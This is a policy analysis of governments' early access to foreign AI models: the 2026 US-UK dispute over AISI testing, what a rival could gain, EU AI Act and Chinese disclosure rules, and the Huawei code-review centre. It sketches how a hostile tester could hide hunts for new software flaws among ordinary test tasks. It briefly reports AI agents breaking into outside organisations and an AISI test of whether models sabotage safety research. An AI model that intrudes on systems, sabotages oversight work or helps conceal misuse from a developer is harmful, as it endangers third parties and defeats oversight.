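Governments rarely explain what they fear from a foreign test, but their decisions about who may use a model first give some indication. In 2026, the US government restricted access to several new American models and reportedly asked developers to keep new ones from British testers for a while. It reportedly wanted to secure the country's own computer systems first. No official seems to have said publicly that British testers might learn how the companies had trained the models.

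### From an export ban to a first look

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and passed some requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order, and Anthropic had to disable both versions for all users. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

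The government partly reversed the order in late June. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "trusted" American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and that more than 100 companies and institutions expected access. *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026) attributes the government's approach to concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse such models.

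OpenAI faced a similar restriction on GPT-5.6 before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a request to offer the model only to a few government-approved partners at first, and calls it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites an unnamed source who told CNN that both the company and the government considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

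In a June executive order, the White House also promised a more general review, in which developers could voluntarily share models with the government 30 days before a wider release (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). The review covers only closed models (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026). The government finalised its testing framework in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

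It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangements were. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for which partners got their models early. The White House called participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

Some of the government's early access was not for safety testing. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reports that the National Security Agency was already using an earlier Mythos model while Anthropic was withholding it from the public over cybersecurity concerns. American officials therefore knew from experience that a government can use an unreleased model for its own work, and had reason to expect that a foreign government would do the same.

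### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), it was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release. Anthropic's announcement said that only certain American organisations had access, and that the company was working with the US government to include foreign partners. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand, so Britain hadn't lost access to every American model.

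On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) took the request to cover these models. If so, AISI could already use the public versions when the request was reported.

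The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position, and credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). AISI then tested pre-release versions of new models from both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI | Anthropic's announcement limits access to American organisations, and AISI's head acknowledged that it had no access |
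| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | One unnamed person familiar with the matter and one unnamed senior American official; an unnamed British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request | A press report, on which the White House and the companies did not immediately comment |
| Before 9 November | AISI tests Mythos 5.2 ahead of its release | AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) |
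| 10 to 13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of its release, with cyber safeguards off | AISI's published results |

The November tests show that Britain had access again, but not who changed the policy or why. The only public accounts of that are The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) and similar articles, which repeat the Telegraph. The 17 days between the reports of the request and its reversal are a poor measure of how long the restriction lasted, because the White House may have made the request well before Politico heard about it.

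This uncertainty makes it harder to explain why Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted the restriction, but Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before the first report of any request. The White House may have asked privately in August. Or Anthropic may have left AISI out without a specific request, because the government had limited the previous Mythos model to American organisations when it first allowed Anthropic to restore it.

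AISI's loss is clearer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and that anyone could use Fable 5.1. AISI could therefore study the model as a customer, but it had no early access and no copy with reduced safeguards like the one Anthropic had provided of Mythos 5. AISI must have received Mythos 5.1 by 23 October, when it published results for the model, so it waited at most about seven weeks after release. During that time, approved American organisations could use it.

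### Why Washington wanted to go first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has extra time to repair or exploit them. An ally might not attack anyone, but its testers could find flaws in software that American agencies also use, and someone could leak or steal what they found.

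This worry is about a head start in using a capability and has little to do with training methods. AISI would have limited use for those anyway because it doesn't build frontier models. American officials worry about copying when the other side is Chinese, and in the same month US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The fact that officials didn't mention training secrets in the British case is therefore poor evidence of what they would fear from a Chinese tester.

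The reported reason fits the government's decision in June to restore Mythos 5 first to organisations that protect infrastructure, as a government might if it wanted weaknesses repaired before others could find them. It fits the September request less well. The official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", even though some new models are much better at hacking than others. The White House also seems to have dropped the request within weeks, which may have been long enough to finish reviewing a few models but was hardly long enough to secure a large country's computer systems.

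The official's other reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations shouldn't interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain feared Washington alone would review frontier AI. National control and cybersecurity could both have played a part. Since the explanation comes from one unnamed official and the testing framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

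### Testing between the United States and China

There is no public record of a Chinese body testing an unreleased American model, or of an American body testing an unreleased Chinese one. The nearest case is Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested before Moonshot published the weights, but customers could already use K3 as a service. The American and Chinese governments could have a secret arrangement, though nothing in their public dealings suggests one.

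Neither government appears to have publicly offered the other such access in 2025 or 2026. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, calls for CAISI to investigate Chinese models and for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

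Chinese officials have sounded more willing to cooperate, at least in general terms. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, also from July 2025, supports systems for testing AI risks and sharing information about threats, but it doesn't offer foreign governments access to unreleased Chinese models. By September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce was threatening countermeasures over the American distillation accusations, which made an exchange of unreleased models even less likely.

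These positions leave room for agreement on shared safety protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues considered among the safest areas for cooperation between rivals. Butcher reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham has pledged to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek common safety standards. But a common standard would not require either country to give the other's testers access to an unreleased model.

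### How early access could help

A rival with early access would get advance warning. If it learned that a new American model could break into well-defended networks, it could start fixing its most important systems before others had the model. It could also prepare its diplomats and armed forces to deal with a United States that had that ability. The warning would be more useful if the rival could test a version without safeguards, because a test of the public version might measure the filters more than the model's abilities.

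The rival could also use the model during the test. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break into its simulated network. A four-week test (672 hours) would allow about 43 such attempts in a row. Running 100 at a time would allow about 4,300, for around $720,000. If finding a flaw in real software took similar time and money, a hostile tester could collect many flaws, then fix them in its own country's systems and exploit them in other countries'.

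The developer might struggle to spot this. Some legitimate tests, such as ExploitBench, use real software with known flaws, and a tester could add a few programs with no known flaws and describe them as new test material. A developer that read the transcripts might notice when the model found something new, but it would have to check each supposed test flaw against public records. A host that distrusted its tester would probably insist on those checks or allow only simulated targets.

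Early results could also help a rival decide which research to pursue. For example, OpenAI found that Astra can handle much longer tasks without reasoning first. The finding doesn't explain how OpenAI achieved this, but a competitor that had doubted it was possible might move researchers onto the problem. Suppose a rival has 100 researchers split equally between two approaches, and an early test makes it obvious which one works. If the public release would have made it equally obvious four weeks later, early access lets the 50 researchers on the wrong approach switch four weeks sooner, saving 200 researcher-weeks. Real results are rarely so clear, because a tester sees the finished model and has to guess which method made the difference.

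A test could also help a rival estimate how fast the developer will improve. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. One of the four was a pre-release version of Claude. A rival could use similar scenarios to judge how much of its competitor's research the new model could take over. Knowing this would help the rival with long-term planning, and outsiders might need months after release to work it out.

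### Why the gain might be small

Much of this depends on having enough time and queries, and testers often get little of either. Apollo had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. A developer could give a rival's testers even less time, cap their tokens, and refuse to run any task it hadn't approved. It could also withhold the model's raw reasoning or the version without safeguards, but testers would then learn less about the model's dangers.

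Public release usually comes soon after early access. A rival can then use the model through resellers, so what it learned earlier about general skills such as coding loses most of its added value. A rival that used the model without safeguards keeps much more of its advantage, because the public version may refuse the same requests for as long as it is on sale.

A rival may also be able to steal a model. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies don't have the security to stop an adversary country from stealing their models. A state with a stolen copy could run it without limits or supervision, so it would learn almost nothing more from a supervised test. Irving was judging the companies' defences and did not claim that a theft had happened. Stealing a model also takes effort and risks discovery, so a test might help a state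 decide whether a particular model was worth stealing.

A rival with strong models of its own would gain less from early access, because a country whose best model is only slightly weaker can find most of the same software flaws by itself. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Chinese companies may also have better models that they haven't released.

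### Four weeks of access and a three-month lag

Raschka's estimate can be used to work out how much time early access would save a rival. Suppose the rival can test an American model with safeguards off, but only for the four weeks before its release, and that an equally capable downloadable model appears three months, or 13 weeks, after the release. The rival can run the downloadable model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

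| What the rival wants | Without early access | With early access | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use the new model with safeguards on | From release | From 4 weeks before release | 4 weeks |
| To use a model of this ability with safeguards off | From 13 weeks after release | From 4 weeks before release until release, then again from 13 weeks after | Starts 17 weeks earlier, but only for 4 weeks |
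| To have an equally good model of its own | 13 weeks after release | 9 weeks after release at the earliest | At most 4 weeks from starting earlier |

The last row overstates how much time a rival would save. It assumes that none of the work of catching up can start until the rival sees the new model, but competing developers are already training their own. Four weeks would be about 31% of a three-month lag, but starting earlier would probably save much less time than that, except perhaps in hacking, where the raw reasoning traces could help most with training.

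The second row matters most for security. For four weeks, the rival could use the model to do things it otherwise couldn't do until a comparable downloadable model came out. Anything it found in that time, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, could remain useful for the whole 17 weeks unless someone else found and fixed it.

The lag may also be longer for hacking than for general ability. AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. With a lag of four to seven months, the test would give the rival its first safeguards-off access about 21 to 34 weeks sooner. This advantage shrinks as the lag gets shorter.

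The defensive value of the extra four weeks depends on whom the rival fears. Suppose it needs ten weeks to repair its most important systems. If it mainly fears criminals who will use a downloadable model, it can start on release day and finish three weeks before that model arrives, so early access makes no difference. Early access would change the outcome against these criminals only if the repairs took between 13 and 17 weeks. But if the rival fears the US government, which may have the model 30 days before release, it is already exposed while it waits for release. Early access would let it begin repairs at about the same time as the Americans.

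Actual windows can be much shorter than four weeks. With GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI knew the main findings at most a week before the public did. The American review could shorten foreign windows further. If a developer shares a model with the US government 30 days before release, and foreign testers must wait for that review to end, they get no early access unless the US finishes early or the developer delays the release.

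### When a model is never released

If the developer instead kept the model for its own use, almost everything a foreign tester learned would be information its government could not get otherwise, except by spying or theft.

The head start would also last longer. Suppose the unreleased model is six months ahead of anything on sale, and that downloadable models catch up three months after public closed ones do. A rival that tested the unreleased model would learn about its abilities six months before any customer could see something similar. It would also first get access without safeguards about nine months before a comparable downloadable model appeared. The lead could grow if the developer used the unreleased model to speed up its own research.

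A decision not to release a model may not last, however. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but on 9 June it launched Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. A rival that had tested Mythos Preview in April would have had about two months' warning of Fable 5's abilities, and longer for those that its safeguards block.

Many powerful models are now only partly public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable. A rival state could try to get in through a front company or by hacking an approved user, and it would have more targets as the list of users grew. A state that could get in this way would gain less from a formal test than one with no other way to reach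 the restricted version.

If a host offered a rival a test of a fully secret model, the offer itself would confirm that the model existed. The rival might learn that the host was further ahead than expected, and could speed up its own programme even if the test never took place.

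## What regulatory documents disclose to foreign states

A government can also learn about a foreign model by legally requiring its developer to hand over documents. This may work better than testing for finding out how the developer trained the model. AISI's and CAISI's published reports contain almost nothing about training, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers to describe it.

| Regime | What developers provide | Who receives it | Main protection |
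|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Technical documentation, safety reports and, if the Commission orders an evaluation, access to the model | The AI Office, sometimes national authorities or appointed experts; the public gets a summary of the training data | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and delete data they no longer need |
| China | A security assessment and an algorithm filing | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
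| California, and New York from 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Anyone can read the framework; incident reports go to state officials | Companies can redact sensitive details from the framework |

### What the EU asks developers to write down

Article 53, the AI Act's main documentation rule, requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Annex XI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the documentation.

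| Subject | What the developer must document |
|---|---|
| Architecture and size | The type of architecture and the number of parameters |
| Training | Methods and techniques, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model optimises for |
| Data | Type and origin, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and the number of data points |
| Computing | The amount of computation and the training time |
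| Energy | Known or estimated consumption |
| Evaluations (systemic risk only) | Methods, criteria and results |
| Testing and adaptation (systemic risk only) | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), alignment and fine-tuning |
| System design (systemic risk only) | How the software components fit together |

Full answers on training and data could save a rival months of experiments, but developers can keep their answers about a model's design short. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, includes a form for this documentation. The form recommends about 20 words on the architecture and 100 on the main design specifications, which is too little to explain how to train the model. It has separate parts for the training process, data, computing and energy, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose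 AI Code of Practice*, and the answers there may reveal more.

The form also limits who sees what. Only the AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures. National authorities, and companies that want to build on the model, are told only which of eight ranges the number falls in. The highest range, "more than 1 trillion", covers both a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one ten times as large. A rival that used a front company to pose as a customer would therefore learn little from the form.

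Some items reveal more in combination. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about

C ≈ 6ND

calculations, where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of training tokens. If a filing gave 300 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a reader could estimate that the developer had used 20 trillion tokens. This would go wrong for a mixture of experts, because the form asks for the total number of parameters. If only a tenth of them worked on each token, the real figure would be about 200 trillion. The AI Office can ask for the amount of data directly, so the formula would mainly help someone who had obtained only part of a filing.

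Developers must also publish a training data summary, which foreign governments can read. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses the risk that the Commission's template for this summary will lead companies to disclose too little.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyber and physical attack. Companies that follow the Code send the AI Office safety reports on this work. A description of how a company protects its weights could help a thief decide where to break in, though it wouldn't help a rival train a model.

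These duties probably reveal least about the models a foreign state could learn most from. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that kept its best model for internal research could therefore argue that it had nothing to file. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but it isn't clear how early in development that power begins.

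### From documents to weights

Under Article 91 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can request any information beyond the form that it needs to check a company's compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, so the company learns something about the regulator's concerns. Under Article 92, in the same edition, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

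The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines those means broadly. They can include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, the power to inspect and modify the system during a test, and every level of access the company gives its own staff. On paper, the EU can therefore demand more than AISI is known to have obtained by agreement.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This would help keep the Commission's questions secret, but the developer would lose its own record of what the evaluators had looked at or copied, and would have to trust them more.

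The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. These experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These rules do not bar an expert from evaluating several competing companies, even though information could leak from one company to another.

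### Who else can see the file

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities can request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it.

Material filed with the AI Office can also reach regulators outside the EU. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A developer that files in Brussels may therefore have to consider which other governments have such an agreement.

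Competitors have more limited access to these documents. If the Commission is considering a fine, the accused company can see the evidence against it. Suppose the Commission accused one developer of weak safeguards and the case file included another developer's documents. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read those documents in full, but couldn't share them or use them outside the case. The company's own staff would see redacted versions. An expert who took a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation would have to tell the Commission, but the rules don't forbid the move. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the outside experts too.

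### Industry's objection and the Commission's answer

In April 2026, two industry groups objected to a draft of the regulation. BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that weights are trade secrets and prime targets for hostile states, and that regulators elsewhere expect developers to guard them closely. It warned that an EU demand for weights would set a precedent for countries with "weaker security, rule-of-law, or adversarial interests". It also wanted to keep the logs, because companies need them to check that the Commission is using its access only for the evaluation.

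CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, worried more about who would see the material. It wanted to ban experts with poor security, require experts to delete what they receive, and tighten limits on competitors' access to the file. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, supported the broad access powers as a useful clarification of the Act.

The Commission responded mostly by keeping its powers. The final regulation still covers access to weights and source code, as well as employee-level access, and still lets the Commission have logging disabled. The draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* would also have let it have logging measures removed, but the final text mentions only disabling them. The final text also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of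 the evaluation" and applies the Act's rules on cybersecurity and deletion to outside experts. Companies can object to an expert's appointment but can't veto it, and they have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft.

BSA's concern about weights is stronger than its concern about precedent, because no promise from the Commission could undo a leak, whereas China could demand the weights whether or not the EU had done so first. BSA also claims that controlled access through an interface, joint testing or secure facilities would fully meet the AI Office's needs. That may be true of most tests, but perhaps not of those meant to certify that a model is safe.

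In the EU, a company can't automatically refuse to give a regulator information because it is a trade secret. In the 2025 case *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, which Margoni and King discuss, the EU's highest court held that a company unwilling to explain an automated credit decision must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the other side may see. If the same approach applies to AI models, developers will routinely file trade secrets in Brussels, and the safety of those secrets will depend on how well officials protect them.

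### What the EU has demanded so far

Amendments to the Act haven't weakened these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's 27 July 2026 edition of the Act marks no changes to Articles 53, 91 or 92. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned, and it can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

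The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. More than 30 companies received them, and Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies were in the US, Europe and Asia. A Commission spokesman said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

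The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations. It had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

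The Commission at first had little inside knowledge of these incidents. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, as saying that the EU learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. What the companies have since told the AI Office is secret, so outsiders can't judge how much it added to the Commission's knowledge.

There is no public sign that the Commission has demanded weights or source code, or ordered an evaluation under its new powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small couldn't examine many models in depth at once, so the EU will probably rely on documents for some time.

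### Filing in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). Officials can also ask about the source, scale and type of the training data, the rules for labelling it, and how the algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

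China's rules are similar to the EU's on paper, but they reveal little about American frontier models because the developers mostly keep those models out of China. The rules do give the Chinese government information about Chinese models, which may be one reason it has less need for test results on them.

Foreign companies have long worried about what happens to the material they file in China. In a 2018 report, the US Trade Representative complained that Chinese licensing procedures forced companies to disclose sensitive technical details, sometimes to expert panels whose members had ties to competitors. The Chinese government replied that foreign companies transferred technology voluntarily, through ordinary contracts. But in a 2020 trade agreement, China promised to request only necessary information and to keep competing experts from seeing it. That promise somewhat supports the American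 complaint, though China may have made it mainly to end the tariff dispute.

The best-documented case of information from regulatory filings reaching a security service involves software flaws. Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Such reports are valuable to hackers because the company often hasn't fixed the flaw yet.

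In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. This is good evidence that the agency could obtain the reports, but weaker evidence that it used them, because neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council publicly linked a particular report to a particular attack.

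Nobody seems to have traced AI filings in the same way. Most of them would also be much less useful to hackers, because a description of training data doesn't give anyone access to a network. The closest equivalent would be a report of a working jailbreak or of a weakness in a developer's security. If a foreign developer had to file such a report before fixing the problem, the regulator's country could exploit it in the meantime.

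The 2021 rule also bars people in China from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If the rule covers AI models, a tester in China could tell OpenAI about a weakness in one of its models, but couldn't tell AISI until the weakness was public.

### Published frameworks in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar requirement in January 2027. Companies can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

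A foreign state can download these frameworks, so their contents add nothing to what it learns from a test. They may also reduce how much new information a European filing reveals, because companies can use much of the same text for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, in a sample document based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53. The AI Office would then learn new information only from material the company had left out of the public version, such as detailed test results.

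Incident reports are more sensitive. California's emergency services office receives them but does not publish them. A foreign government would have to steal them or wait for the company to describe the incident publicly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July.

### Trade agreements and export controls

Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand from foreign companies. The 2020 agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada bars each country from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling software. Regulators can still ask for the code in a specific investigation if they protect it from disclosure. The agreement between the EU and Britain has a similar rule, also with exceptions.

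These clauses would do little to protect a frontier model. No equivalent clause appears to bind the EU in its dealings with American or Chinese developers. The North American agreement would probably allow requests like the EU's, which are made as part of an evaluation and not as a routine condition of sale. The clauses also predate regulators' interest in weights, so a government could argue that weights aren't source code and demand them. The US has also become less committed to such clauses. In 2023, it withdrew its support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies.

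A government can also restrict what its own developers disclose abroad. On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government functions. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said "important" large models would fall into a second category, in which exports are restricted but possible. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt.

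The government took comments until 15 November and doesn't appear to have issued a final list yet. But a consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) says companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including those that were under way.

The controls would change little for an open model such as Kimi K3, since foreign testers can already download it. But if the AI Office asked the developer of a closed Chinese model for its weights or a detailed account of its training, the developer might need a Chinese licence to answer and could face an EU fine for not answering. Accounts of the draft don't make clear whether giving documents to a foreign regulator would count as an export.

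EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes transferring technology from providing access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. A foreign tester might therefore be able to question a closed Chinese model through an interface without a licence, but not to take a copy out of China.

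### Which items would help a rival most

The table ranks the information the EU can require by how much it would probably help a rival developer. No rival has publicly described using such a filing, so the ranking is a judgement based on the Act's wording and the earlier evidence about reconstruction.

| Rank | Item | What a rival could do with it | How the EU can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Run the model at once and retrain it | Only in an evaluation |
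| 2 | Source code and employee-level access | Copy training tools and perhaps read about failed experiments | Only in an evaluation |
| 3 | Training methods and the reasons for design choices | Skip some experiments | By requesting documents |
| 4 | Data sources and filtering methods | Assemble a similar training set | By requesting documents |
| 5 | Test results, red-teaming and fine-tuning | Learn the model's weak points and judge the developer's progress | By requesting documents |
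| 6 | Architecture and exact size | Estimate running costs and avoid a poor choice of design | By requesting documents |
| 7 | Computation, training time and energy | Estimate the developer's budget and efficiency | By requesting documents |
| 8 | Release dates, licences and usage policies | Almost nothing | Mostly public already |

The level of detail matters most for the third and fourth items. "We filtered web pages for quality" would be useless to a rival, but the filter's settings and the results of the experiments behind them could be very useful. The RUSI taskforce rated access to the training data itself "high" for capability reconstruction, but a description of the data would help much less.

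A state with other aims would rank the disclosures differently. A rival short of chips might value details of computation and energy more, because they show how much performance the developer gets from its hardware. An intelligence service planning to steal the model would probably look first for a description of the developer's security.

There appears to be no public record of a developer's documents leaking from an AI regulator. BSA and CCIA Europe would both have had good reason to cite such a leak in April 2026, and neither did. This is only weak evidence that the material is safe, because the AI Office couldn't compel companies to provide documents until August, and a state that stole them would have no reason to say so.

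The risk may grow as the AI Office collects more files. A thief who broke into it could find documents from more than 30 companies without breaking into each one. The companies would still hold far more detailed material. If Geoffrey Irving is right that they couldn't stop an adversary state from stealing their models, such a state would gain little from the AI Office's shorter descriptions, except for those of companies it hadn't broken into.

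## Lessons from source-code reviews between states and foreign suppliers

Rival states have left almost no record of testing each other's AI models, but governments have examined other foreign technology for more than 20 years. They usually ask to see a product's source code so they can check for hidden weaknesses before relying on it. British security officials directed a laboratory owned by the Chinese company Huawei. A contractor for a Russian defence agency read the code of an American security product on its maker's premises. Microsoft let dozens of governments, including Russia's and China's, look at the code of Windows.

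### Who ran the Huawei centre

Huawei, which makes equipment for phone and broadband networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The centre was part of an arrangement with the British government meant to reduce the risks of using Huawei's equipment in critical networks. In a reply to Parliament's intelligence committee, the UK Government (2013) quoted the committee's complaint that the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after the network operator BT had awarded Huawei a contract. The committee also credited the government with using Huawei's concern for its reputation to get the company to invest in the centre.

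The committee also wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the centre's staff. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, rejected this. As Huawei employees, the staff had complete access to the company's code, equipment and engineers. Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders.

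The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how British officials instead took control of most other things that mattered.

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Ownership and employment | Huawei |
| Security clearance | The British government, at the level it requires of intelligence officers |
| Senior appointments | GCHQ, in consultation with Huawei |
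| Choice of products to examine | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ |
| Disputes on the oversight board | GCHQ, whose representative chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy |
| Yearly check of independence from Huawei's headquarters | The accountants Ernst & Young, at the government's expense |

Both sides also had to approve the building. British security teams judged it secure enough for sensitive work, and Huawei accredited it to hold all the company's source code.

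### What the centre found

In 2018, the centre's staff of fewer than 40 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives examples from the software of a 4G base station. One version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later version had only six, but it still seemed vulnerable to 10 publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The centre also counted more than 600 uses of unsafe memory-copying functions, although Huawei's own rules required safe ones. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, which would mislead anyone searching the code for unsafe functions.

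The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei (2019) went further and announced that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. That doesn't follow, because at the time the centre couldn't confirm that it was reading the same code that ran in British networks.

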